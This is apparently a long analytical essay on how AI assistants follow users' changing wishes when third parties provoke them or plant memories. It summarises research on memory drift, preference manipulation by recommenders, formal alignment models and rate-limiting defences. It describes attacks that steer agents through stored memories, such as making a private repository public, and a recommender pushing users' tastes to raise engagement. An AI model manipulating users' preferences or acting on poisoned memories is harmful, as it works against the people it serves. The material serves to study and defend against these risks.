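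A third party could exploit this drift by pestering the novelist with trivial requests, which would give her good reason to tell the assistant to stop asking for approval. If the assistant stored that as a general rule, it might later send a contract without checking with her. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues studied conversations without provocation.

Their defence, StateGuard, has other AI models review each edit after the conversation and undo the risky ones. The strictest version cut the average scores to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed only about 5 per cent of the risky edits, but it also undid about half or more of the harmless ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. Asking would work well for drift the user never intended.

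### Traits that leak into unrelated actions

A stored preference can also affect unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents notes about a user's private life and then set them professional tasks. In one example, the notes describe someone who skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should run a comprehensive check first, but the notes may lead it to choose a quick one.

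Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios covering five traits, among them impatience, thrift and a relaxed attitude to risk. For each scenario, the researchers counted how many important settings changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no notes. The eight models they tested changed 38 to 83 per cent of the settings when given notes about these traits, and 5 to 12 per cent when given neutral notes.

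The researchers kept refining these scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the results are worst cases and don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use. But real tools have the weakness too. An automated scan of 6,062 real tools flagged 608 as vulnerable. The researchers then tested copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and caused drift in 42 of the flagged ones and three of the others. In one test, an agent made a project with regulated medical code public instead of private.

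Memory software can make the problem worse by dropping the context. If a note that someone skims novels becomes "prefers speed", the agent can't tell that the preference has nothing to do with catalogues. In experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, such notes shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an outright order to be hasty. Pushing the activity back the other way corrected 49 of 66 bad settings.

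A provocation could therefore cause harm in an unrelated task. If someone keeps the novelist waiting until she snaps that she hates delays, the assistant may store impatience as one of her traits and later skip a check on a tax form to save time. The third party might not intend this, and the novelist would be unlikely to connect the two events.

Simple defences help only partly. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of worsened settings fell from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the 7 per cent with neutral notes. A separate filter removed every misleading note from the benchmark. But in a test where relevant and irrelevant notes were harder to tell apart, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant notes and let through about 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

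### Correcting what the assistant remembers

Many assistants let users see and delete stored memories, and Microsoft advises people to look for entries they don't remember creating. This helps against planted notes but is less useful against provocation, because the novelist will remember giving the order and may see nothing suspicious about it. The note "declines meetings with her editor" looks like a settled choice. If it also includes the date and the evidence, as Lu, Guo and colleagues' records could, she can see that it came from a single angry evening.

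The assistant also needs to keep the old preference so that it can restore that preference later. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record, which helps an assistant distinguish the current preference from the one it replaced. If the assistant overwrites the old preference instead, the novelist can delete the angry note, but she will have to explain again how she likes to work with her editor.

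Undoing the consequences is harder. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on AI systems with lasting memory in *Always-On Agents* and found that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or reversing its effects. They call rollback, or returning the system to an earlier state, the rarest capability. Rollback would require the assistant to record which actions each note had influenced. With that record, the novelist could at least find out which meetings the assistant had declined and write to her editor herself.

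## Which changes in the user should the AI follow?

Reversing an AI's actions helps only if the AI should not have followed the user's new wish. That can be hard to judge, because some people are later glad that someone provoked them.

### A false rumour and a true report

Suppose Nina and Ruth each have a mother in a care home and an AI assistant that handles the family's contracts and messages. The owner of a rival home wants their business. He sends Nina an invented story that staff at her mother's home hit the residents. He sends Ruth real footage of staff hitting residents at her mother's home. Within a minute, both women are furious and tell their assistants to end the contract and find their mothers another home.

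The rival has the same selfish motive in both cases, and the women are equally angry and change their minds equally fast. But Nina would withdraw her order if she learned the truth, while Ruth will probably always stand by hers. Ruth's change of mind is both a provoked shift and an endorsed change. An AI that blocked every change involving a self-interested third party, a burst of anger or a sudden reversal would leave Ruth's mother with people who hit her.

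Motive, emotion and speed still give the assistant reasons to check. An assistant that knows who sent the story, for instance, could look for an inspection report before ending Nina's contract. But the truth of what the user saw doesn't settle every case either. Suppose Ruth also orders her assistant to publish the home address of the carer in the footage. The footage is genuine, but by next week she may be horrified at what she did. The same provocation has produced one wish that the assistant should follow and another that it probably shouldn't.

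Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a rule about the beliefs that shape people's preferences. Under this rule, an AI should not make the user's factual errors worse, and may help correct them where there is reliable evidence. Their formula is stricter, because it does not allow the expected error to grow from one step to the next, whoever causes it. Read literally, it would require Nina's assistant to challenge the rumour. The rule covers only facts, so it gives no guidance on the carer's address, which is a matter of moral disagreement.

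### A model of a user who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state the problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent tries to maximize its expected total score. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences don't either.

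A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a parameter θ for the user's state of mind. It covers anything that affects how the user judges the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.

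In the simplest example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. He scores the two actions like this:

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out normal and the system acts three times. If it does nothing, he gives it 10 points each time, or 30 in total. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he hates the first batch (−100) but loves the next two (100 each), for a total of 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob would give the three batches a total of −300, while the final Bob would give them 300.

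No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, so the designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing:

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | What the system does to normal Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Nothing |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, ignoring later steps | Nothing |
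| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how he develops | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that could arise | Nothing |

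Initial reward favours earlier preferences, real-time and myopic reward favour current ones, and final reward favours later ones. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to real-time reward, while chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come closest to final reward.

Sticking to the user's earliest preferences also has risks, because the AI can change the user's preferences by serving the old ones. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Under initial reward, his assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he hates the life once he has it.

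### Why cautious rules favour doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose two of the cautious rules. One is ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), which allows a policy only if every version of the user that could arise would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better for some version of the user and worse for none.

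Doing nothing always passes because it ties with itself. Any other policy fails if even one version of the user objects. Normal Bob objects to conspiracy theories, and conspiracy-theorist Bob's approval can't override that objection.

Constrained real-time reward requires the user's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. That rules out any action that might teach, persuade or upset the user. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this rule.

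Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action would satisfy every version of the user, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran reply that AI systems inevitably shape their users' preferences, so designers should govern that influence, and to do so they must decide which changes count as improvements. Doing nothing can also be harmful, as it would be for Ruth's mother. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues more generally that AI should neither change people's values illegitimately nor obstruct legitimate changes.

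A designer can't tell from the scores alone which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it when she is energetic. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet a rule that uses only the scores must treat them the same way. It would also treat Nina and Ruth alike, unless the model separates what they believe from what they want. With that separation, a designer could score each action as the user would if her beliefs were correct.

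### Adding a third party to the model

Carroll and colleagues' model has no third party, but it is easy to add one by letting that person's action, e, affect the user too:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a, e)

Suppose a third party provokes a calm user, who then gives a furious order. The AI can obey or wait. Using Bob's numbers, the calm user scores waiting at 10 and obeying at −100, while the furious user scores waiting at −100 and obeying at 100. Assume for now that the AI's choice doesn't affect how long the new wish lasts. Working through the rules gives these results:

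| Notion of alignment | If the wish passes | If the user stands by it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time or myopic reward | Obey | Obey |
| Natural shifts or constrained real-time reward | Obey | Obey |
| Initial reward or ParetoUD | Wait | Wait |
| Final reward | Wait | Obey |

(Privileged reward again depends on which version of the user the designer picks.)

Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward don't protect this user, although they protected Bob. Carroll and colleagues define the natural course of a person's preferences as whatever happens when the AI does nothing. The third party provokes the user whether or not the AI acts, so the resulting anger counts as natural. Constrained real-time reward would even forbid the AI to calm the user down, because that would alter the course the provoker had set. Kanwal and Tran similarly concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough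 when a person's preferences already reflect a harm such as addiction.

If the designer instead defined the natural course as what would have happened without the third party, Ruth's decision to move her mother would also count as unnatural.

Many personal assistants probably belong in the first row. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants use their current estimate of the user's preferences as their target.

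Only final reward distinguishes a passing wish from a lasting one. It failed in Bob's case because the system could determine what he wanted at the end, and the same problem arises if the AI can prolong the user's anger. A user who stays furious scores obeying at 100, while one who calms down scores waiting at only 10, so the AI gets a higher score by keeping the user furious. Obeying might prolong the anger even if the AI isn't trying to. As Andrade and Ariely suggested, people who have acted in anger may treat what they did as evidence of what they value.

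### How often people change their answers unprovoked

People also change their minds when nobody has provoked them, which makes a passing wish harder to spot. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They answered 60 of these questions in each of up to five sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

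On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. People who weighed more features or found a question harder changed their answers more often, so the changes weren't just careless slips.

This inconsistency made people harder to predict. The researchers trained AI models on some of participants' answers and tested them on the rest. With one type of neural network, trained separately for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent participants than for the 147 most consistent. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. For the least consistent group, predictions also became less accurate over time in three of four tests.

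Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that people's choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, so the AI would also need to know people's reasons.

These were hypothetical choices about strangers, but they suggest that a reversal is weak evidence of provocation. Suppose third parties provoke one order in every hundred, that provoked users always reverse their orders by the next day, and that other users do so 10 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 orders, users would reverse 10 provoked ones and 99 ordinary ones. An AI that took every reversal as a sign of provocation would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

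### Whether the user would agree when calm

One test is whether the user would endorse the change when calm. Kanwal and Tran propose a version called reflective endorsement, which limits how much the user may regret the AI's actions by the end of a chosen period. The answer can depend on when the period ends, so they suggest that a designer could instead require the user to approve throughout a range of times.

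A user who has calmed down may still have the facts wrong. By Thursday Nina may be calm and still want to move her mother because she believes the rumour. A calm judgement is also not always a better one. A month later, the footage may have faded from Ruth's memory. Once calm, she may no longer see why moving her mother seemed so urgent, and she may decide that it is too much trouble.

The AI also has to predict what the user's future self would say, perhaps from how often the user has regretted similar orders. Ruth has probably never moved her mother out of a care home before, so the assistant would have little evidence to use.

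### Preferences about how one's preferences change

The user may also have views on what should be allowed to change their mind. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't enjoy a trashy film. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. For example, Ruth might say she wants to be moved by true reports of cruelty, even from people with something to sell, but not by insults.

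In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that an AI can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning users' views about how their own preferences change. Knowing what caused a change isn't enough, because some people are pleased that a recommender changed their tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't represent these views directly, since its reward functions score the AI's actions but not changes in the user's state of mind.

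Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change the user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. An assistant could do this with a message that it screens, but not with a gesture on the motorway, which the passenger sees as soon as the car detects it.

They also warn that a system could get around the user's meta-preferences by changing them first. A third party could do the same, for example by telling Ruth for months that people who don't act on their anger are cowards. That would take more effort than an insult, because meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Still, as Franklin and colleagues say, a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

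### Instructions written in advance

A user can also tell the AI in advance how to treat orders given in a hot state. Psychiatry has a precedent in the self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes it as an agreement between a patient and a treatment team. The patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and can't withdraw that consent in the circumstances the directive was written for. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

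Many people who might use a self-binding directive support having them. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers from 565 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82 per cent supported the directives, 12 per cent rejected them and the rest were unsure. Nearly nine in ten supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Among the 65 who rejected the directives, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid, and about half raised practical problems. The survey went to a charity's mailing list, and only about 6 per cent of the people on it completed the survey, so the true level of support may be different.

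These patients had often lived through the state they were planning for, and 62 per cent had been hospitalised for their mental health at least once. Someone who has never argued furiously with a care home has less experience to draw on. Anger is also not an illness, and an assistant has no clinical team to decide when the instruction applies.

The user can avoid that last problem by tying the instruction to events rather than emotions. For example, Nina could tell her assistant that if she orders it to end a long-standing contract within a day of reading an accusation, it should check the accusation and ask her again the next morning. This would save Nina from acting on the rumour. The same instruction would delay Ruth by a night, which matters if her mother is in danger, so it should also let the assistant take protective steps at once, such as arranging for her mother to stay with her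 that evening.

An advance instruction can trap someone who has changed their mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who tells her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order fast food. She may have a passing craving, or she may have reconsidered the whole plan. If the original instruction lets her cancel it with a day's notice, she can still change her mind, but she can't abandon the plan on the spot because of a craving.

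### The right to act in anger

All these tests let something other than the user's present wish decide what the AI does. Many people would object to that for reasons beyond inconvenience.

A woman whose partner has just hit her might, in a rage, tell her assistant to book her a train and move her wages into an account he can't reach. By the next morning, after he has apologised and she has calmed down, she might want to cancel both. An assistant that waited for her to be calm before acting would help to keep her with him. Her anger was a fitting response to what he did, and her later calm may come more from his persuasion than from her own judgement.

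Franklin and colleagues point out that people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They also cite research suggesting that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. If so, the user's calm self has no special authority, and a developer who gives it authority takes sides in an inner conflict for millions of users at once. Delay also tends to favour whoever benefits from the status quo, such as a violent partner or a bad employer.

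Some critics reject the idea of overruling people in a crisis. According to Gergel and colleagues, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does not accept the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. The committee's argument would apply even more strongly to angry people who aren't ill. Adults are allowed to make their own mistakes, and few people would want an assistant to delay an order because its user was too happy.

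One reply is that obeying immediately isn't neutral either, because it lets the provoker choose when the AI listens, and so which of the user's conflicting wishes it carries out. An instruction the user wrote in advance is also the user's own choice, though this doesn't explain why it should override a later one.

The AI can apply many limits without deciding which of the user's selves is the true one. A minimum following distance protects the driver in front, and refusing to publish the carer's address protects the carer. Neither of them agreed to bear the consequences of someone else's anger. When an order mainly affects the user, the AI can consider how easily the user could undo it. The woman can come back on another train and move her wages again, so the assistant should obey her at once.

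The remaining cases are orders that are hard to undo and mainly affect the user, when the user knows the facts and left no earlier instructions. Suppose a colleague truthfully tells a man that his boss has been mocking him, and the man orders his AI assistant to send his resignation. Someone who puts autonomy first would have the assistant send it, perhaps after one warning, while someone more concerned about regret would have it wait until morning. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, though they note that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one. Researchers could find out how many people regret such a resignation a week later, but someone would still have to decide how common regret must be to justify making everyone else wait.

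## Limiting how fast the AI adapts

An assistant that waits until morning to send its user's resignation is limiting how quickly it follows its user. Designers can apply the same idea to everything an AI learns by setting a rate limit, which caps how far the AI's estimate of the user's preferences, or its behaviour, can change in a given time. The AI then doesn't have to detect anger, identify a provoker or decide which of the user's conflicting preferences are the true ones. A rate limit assumes only that provoked wishes don't last as long as endorsed ones, but it makes the user wait for every large change, including good ones.

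### A simple model

Suppose an AI keeps one number, e, between 0 and 1, for how much risk its user wants it to take. At each step the user expresses a level x. The AI moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards x, but never by more than δ:

change in e = α(x − e), but at most δ in either direction

Here α is the adaptation rate. A step might be a second for a car or a day for an assistant.

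The user normally wants 0.2. A third party provokes her into wanting 0.9 for ten steps, and then she returns to 0.2. The AI does something dangerous above 0.6.

With α at 0.5 and no cap, the estimate rises to 0.55 and then 0.725, crossing the danger line at step two and staying above it for nine steps. With a cap of 0.02, it rises by 0.02 a step, peaks at 0.4 and takes about ten more steps to come back down. But if the user has really changed her mind and stays at 0.9, the capped estimate needs 20 steps to reach 0.6 and about 35 to get close to 0.9.

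A designer could get almost the same delay without a cap by lowering α to 0.04. The table compares the three settings. "Total excess" is the sum of the estimate's excess over 0.2 at every step during and after a single ten-step outburst.

| | α = 0.5, no cap | α = 0.04, no cap | α = 0.5, cap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak after a ten-step outburst | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Total excess | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
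| Step at which an endorsed change reaches 0.6 | 2 | 21 | 20 |

Lowering α only spreads the outburst's effect over a longer period, whereas the cap also reduces the total effect. With the cap, the estimate would peak at 0.4 whether the user demanded 0.7 or 1, so the attacker gains nothing by making her angrier and has to keep her angry for longer.

The cap has to apply per period of time rather than per message. If it applied per message, a furious user could move the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6 by sending 20 messages in an hour.

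### Repeated and patient attacks

An attacker who can't keep the user angry for 20 steps in a row can provoke her repeatedly instead. Suppose each outburst lasts 10 steps and she then calms down for 5. The capped estimate rises by 0.2 in each outburst and falls by 0.1 in each pause. It reaches 0.4 at step 10, 0.5 at step 25 and 0.6 at step 40.

The attack makes progress only because the user spends more than half her time provoked. If the pauses also last ten steps, the estimate never gets above about 0.42. A colleague, a relative or a social media feed might keep someone angry for 30 steps out of 40, but a stranger in traffic can't unless the steps are very short.

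*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much effort a gradual attack takes against a similar learner. The paper studies security software that keeps an average of past data and raises an alarm when a new item is more than a set distance, the radius, from that average. The attacker sends an item just inside the radius. The software accepts it as normal and moves the average slightly toward it, so the attacker can send the next item a little further out.

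If each new item always has a weight of 1/n in the average, it shifts the average by 1/n of the radius. With n at 100, the attacker needs 500 items to shift the average by five radii. If the software instead keeps every item in the average and gives each new one less weight than the last, the same shift takes about 14,700 items, but the software also becomes steadily worse at following genuine changes.

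The attacker can move the average much less when most of the data comes from other people. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the data, and the software accepts all the genuine data, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker who supplies a tenth of the data, that limit is 0.11 radii. This suggests that an AI is safer if it learns from many ordinary moments in its user's life, because a provoker can spoil only some of them.

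Kloft and Laskov also consider software that stops learning when it starts to reject too much normal data. An AI could similarly freeze its estimate of its user's preferences when she begins to overrule it unusually often. But a user who has really changed her mind will also overrule it often, so the AI would stop learning just when she needs it to learn.

### Why every rule has a cost

If a provoked change and an endorsed change look identical to the AI for D steps, no rule, even one more sophisticated than a simple cap, can resist the provoked change for those D steps without delaying the endorsed one just as long. Under any rule, the AI's response depends on what it has observed so far, which is the same in both cases. Randomizing the response doesn't help, because the AI would then follow both changes with the same probability.

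The AI can shorten the delay only by finding information that distinguishes the two changes sooner. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of memory systems, one that kept a fixed summary of the user adapted slowest, with a lag score of 7.2, yet 40.5 per cent of poisoning attempts against it succeeded. CAPTURE, which uses more information about each claim, adapted faster, with a lag score of 3.4, and let through far fewer attempts. However, those attacks planted false preferences, and a system has less evidence for detecting a provoked wish.

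A related proof concerns the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy readings. In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) let an adversary replace some of the readings. If the adversary controls a random set of fewer than half the readings, the researchers' algorithm performs nearly as well as one that knows which readings are false.

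An adversary who can choose the timing is much harder to resist. Suppose there are 1,000 readings and the adversary may corrupt 50. He waits for the last 100, invents a second path that starts from the true position and moves just as randomly, and replaces half of those readings with ones from the invented path. The readings now support both paths equally, so no algorithm can determine which is real. Any estimate will differ from at least one of the paths by at least half the distance between them, and that path may be the real one.

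Provokers also choose when to act, so their attacks resemble this case more than random corruption. Chen and colleagues also show that discarding extreme readings fails when the true quantity can drift far. A user's real preferences can also drift far over the years, so an AI that ignored anything far from its original estimate would eventually ignore the user altogether.

### How long to wait

The longer a wish lasts, the less likely it is to be a passing one. Suppose a third party provokes half of all sudden changes in what the user wants, and the user endorses the rest. A provoked wish has a one in four chance of ending at each step, while an endorsed wish lasts. After n steps, the odds that a surviving wish is provoked rather than endorsed are 0.75ⁿ to 1. If following a provoked wish does ten times as much harm per step as ignoring an endorsed one, the AI should follow the wish once 10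 × 0.75ⁿ falls below 1, which happens at step 9.

If following a provoked wish does 100 times as much harm as ignoring an endorsed one, the AI should wait until step 17. That is only eight steps later than if it did 10 times as much harm. If following a provoked wish does no more harm than ignoring an endorsed one, the AI should obey at once.

Statisticians find a similar pattern when they try to detect a change in a stream of data quickly without raising false alarms. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes lower bounds on the delay that hold for any method with a given rate of false alarms. In *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025), the bound for long streams of data grows with

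log(1/p) / K

where p is the permitted probability of a false alarm and K measures how different the data looks after the change. If the change shifts normally distributed readings by one standard deviation, K is 1, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3 steps to the bound. If it shifts them by half a standard deviation, K is 0.25 and the same improvement adds about 9.2 steps. As the data before and after the change becomes more alike, K approaches 0 and the bound grows without limit.

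*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) addresses a problem closer to provocation, in which a method must detect an important change quickly while ignoring an unimportant "nuisance" change. A preference shift provoked by a third party is a nuisance change, but no such method can distinguish it from a change the user endorses as long as both produce the same data.

These calculations also assume that the rule doesn't affect how long provoked wishes last. But an attacker who learns that the AI obeys at step 9 will try to keep the user angry until step 10.

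### Ordinary moods and real changes

The AI also has to cope with ordinary variation, since people's wishes go up and down when nobody is provoking them. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, analyses programs that follow a moving target from noisy observations, and mentions recommendation systems whose users' preferences shift as an example. When the program observes the target directly, apart from the noise, its update is the uncapped version of the simple model. Its total squared error over T steps is then at most

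g²/α + ατσ²T/(2 − α) + W/α²

- **g** is the error in the first estimate.
- **σ²** is the size of the noise, and **τ** measures how long the noise persists from one step to the next. It is 1 when each step's noise is independent of the last.
- **W** adds up the squares of the target's movements.

A small α reduces the effect of noise (the middle term) but makes the AI slower to correct a bad first estimate and to follow real changes.

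Suppose a user's wishes vary randomly by about 0.2, and over 1,000 steps she makes one lasting change from 0.2 to 0.9. If the random variations are independent from one step to the next, Khodadadian's formula for balancing noise against lag gives an adaptation rate α of about 0.29. If her moods persist, with a correlation of 0.8 between one step and the next, it gives about 0.14. An AI should therefore adapt more slowly to a user whose moods last, even if nobody provokes her.

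Khodadadian proves that, under certain conditions, no method can beat a well-chosen constant α by more than a fixed factor, even if it sees all the observations before making any estimate. That factor could be large, since the proved upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how errors grow than for judging how much a cleverer method could reduce them.

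The theory also assumes that the noise averages to zero. A provoker pushes the user in one direction, so averaging more observations doesn't remove the effect.

Khodadadian also suggests running several trackers with different values of α and combining them, which an AI could do if it doesn't know how changeable its user's preferences are. It would compare the trackers using extra observations that contain no systematic error. An assistant could get similar observations by asking the user about her preferences at random times, provided she is usually calm.

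Momentum, a common way of smoothing updates, can make the lag worse because it keeps an estimate moving in its recent direction. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that momentum adds a period of misalignment after each change. At a momentum setting of 0.9, this penalty multiplies the error bound by about 4.6. After a provocation, an estimate with momentum could keep rising after the user had calmed down.

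Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, found a similar trade-off in Adam, a widely used training method that averages past updates. In their simulations, Adam did better than a simpler method when noise was the main problem, and worse when the target moved quickly. So no single amount of smoothing will suit both a moody user with stable values and an even-tempered user whose life is changing.

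### Limits on how far an AI may change its user

A rate limit restricts how much the user's latest wishes can change the AI. Other researchers have proposed limits on how much the AI can change the user. In their proposal for constructive alignment, Kanwal and Tran call this bounded influence, and it has two conditions:

Δ(t) < δmax at every step t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the user's expected preferences with the AI and her expected preferences under a baseline policy. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for an AI tutor, what a human tutor would do. B is a budget for the AI's total influence.

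Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures the whole gap that has built up by step t. The first condition therefore limits how far the user may end up from the baseline, and an AI could move the user almost that far in one step. The second condition penalises lasting changes. If B is 2 and the AI shifts the user by 0.1, a lasting change uses up the whole budget after 20 steps, even if the user has simply learned to enjoy mathematics.

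Like the natural shifts reward, these conditions can miss a provocation that would happen regardless of what the AI does. If a stranger's insult moves her from 0.2 to 0.9 whichever policy the AI follows, Δ(t) is zero. The conditions also don't directly limit obedience, so the AI may act on 0.9 immediately. They would detect a problem only if the AI's own actions changed her further, for example by keeping her angry.

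In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose training recommender systems to avoid changing their users' tastes. They first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then score the recommender's choices by three sets of preferences: the ones users have at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if shown random items.

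The penalty was tested on simulated users. A "short-sighted" recommender considers only the next choice, while a "long-term" one tries to maximise engagement over many. The penalty makes the recommender score well by all three standards, not just by current preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
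| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that made their choices easier to predict. It served them badly by the standards of their earlier selves. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30 per cent and largely prevented the recommender from pushing users this way. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, so the results don't show how often real recommenders change users' tastes.

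This method would be better at detecting provocations that reach the user through the feed. A random feed would probably show a political party's insult less often, so comparing the two feeds would reveal some of the insult's effect. If a rival phones the user instead, she gets angry under either feed, and the comparison can't detect the call's effect.

Scoring a recommender by the user's starting preferences can still show that it is following her anger, because the score doesn't depend on who caused the change. But this method also penalises changes she endorses, and Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static.

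### Limiting actions instead of estimates

Limiting how fast an AI learns its user's preferences doesn't stop it from carrying out a direct order. The assistant in the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can infer new preferences, but stores them only when it has consistent evidence from several sessions. One evening of anger would be unlikely to change the stored preferences. However, the user's current request takes precedence over anything stored, so the assistant would still follow an order the user gave in anger.

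The rules bar the assistant from automatically restoring a preference that its user has rejected, which could also make an angry rejection last. If she angrily rejects a preference she has held for years, she may have to restore it herself.

Designers can also slow the effect of direct orders by capping how fast the AI's behaviour changes. For example, a car could shorten its following gap by no more than a tenth of a second per minute, whatever its passenger says. Going from two seconds to half a second would then take 15 minutes, by which time the driver who provoked the passenger would probably be gone. The car would still need a fixed minimum gap in case the passenger stayed angry.

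Capping behaviour also lets the AI keep an accurate estimate of what its user wants. It can register that she is furious and now wants 0.9, and use that to decide when to check with her again. If the cap applies to the estimate instead, the AI may treat her as someone who mildly prefers 0.3.

A cap that makes the assistant adapt gradually doesn't work for all-or-nothing acts, such as sending a resignation letter. For these, the assistant needs either a fixed waiting period or a slow-moving estimate of the user's preferences that has to reach a threshold before it may act.

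### Slower for what can't be undone

The AI could keep two estimates, a fast one for acts that are easy to reverse and a slow one for acts that aren't. In the simple model, the fast estimate has an α of 0.5 and no cap, and the slow one has a cap of 0.02. A user provoked for ten steps could have her assistant mute a colleague almost immediately. But the slow estimate would peak at 0.4, so the assistant wouldn't send her resignation letter. If she had really decided to leave, the assistant would mute the colleague at step 2 and be ready to send the letter after about 20 steps.

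Kanwal and Tran offer a reason for this, which they call empowerment under uncertainty. When an AI is unsure what a person wants, or her preferences are unstable, it should favour actions that keep her future options open. If she hasn't sent a letter, she can still send it tomorrow, but once she has, her employer may not let her withdraw it.

However, an attacker may be able to cause a serious loss through small, reversible acts. The user could have the AI mute one colleague, decline a meeting and leave a shared project, and within days she may have lost her job without resigning. The AI would have to consider the combined effect of its recent actions as well as each one separately.

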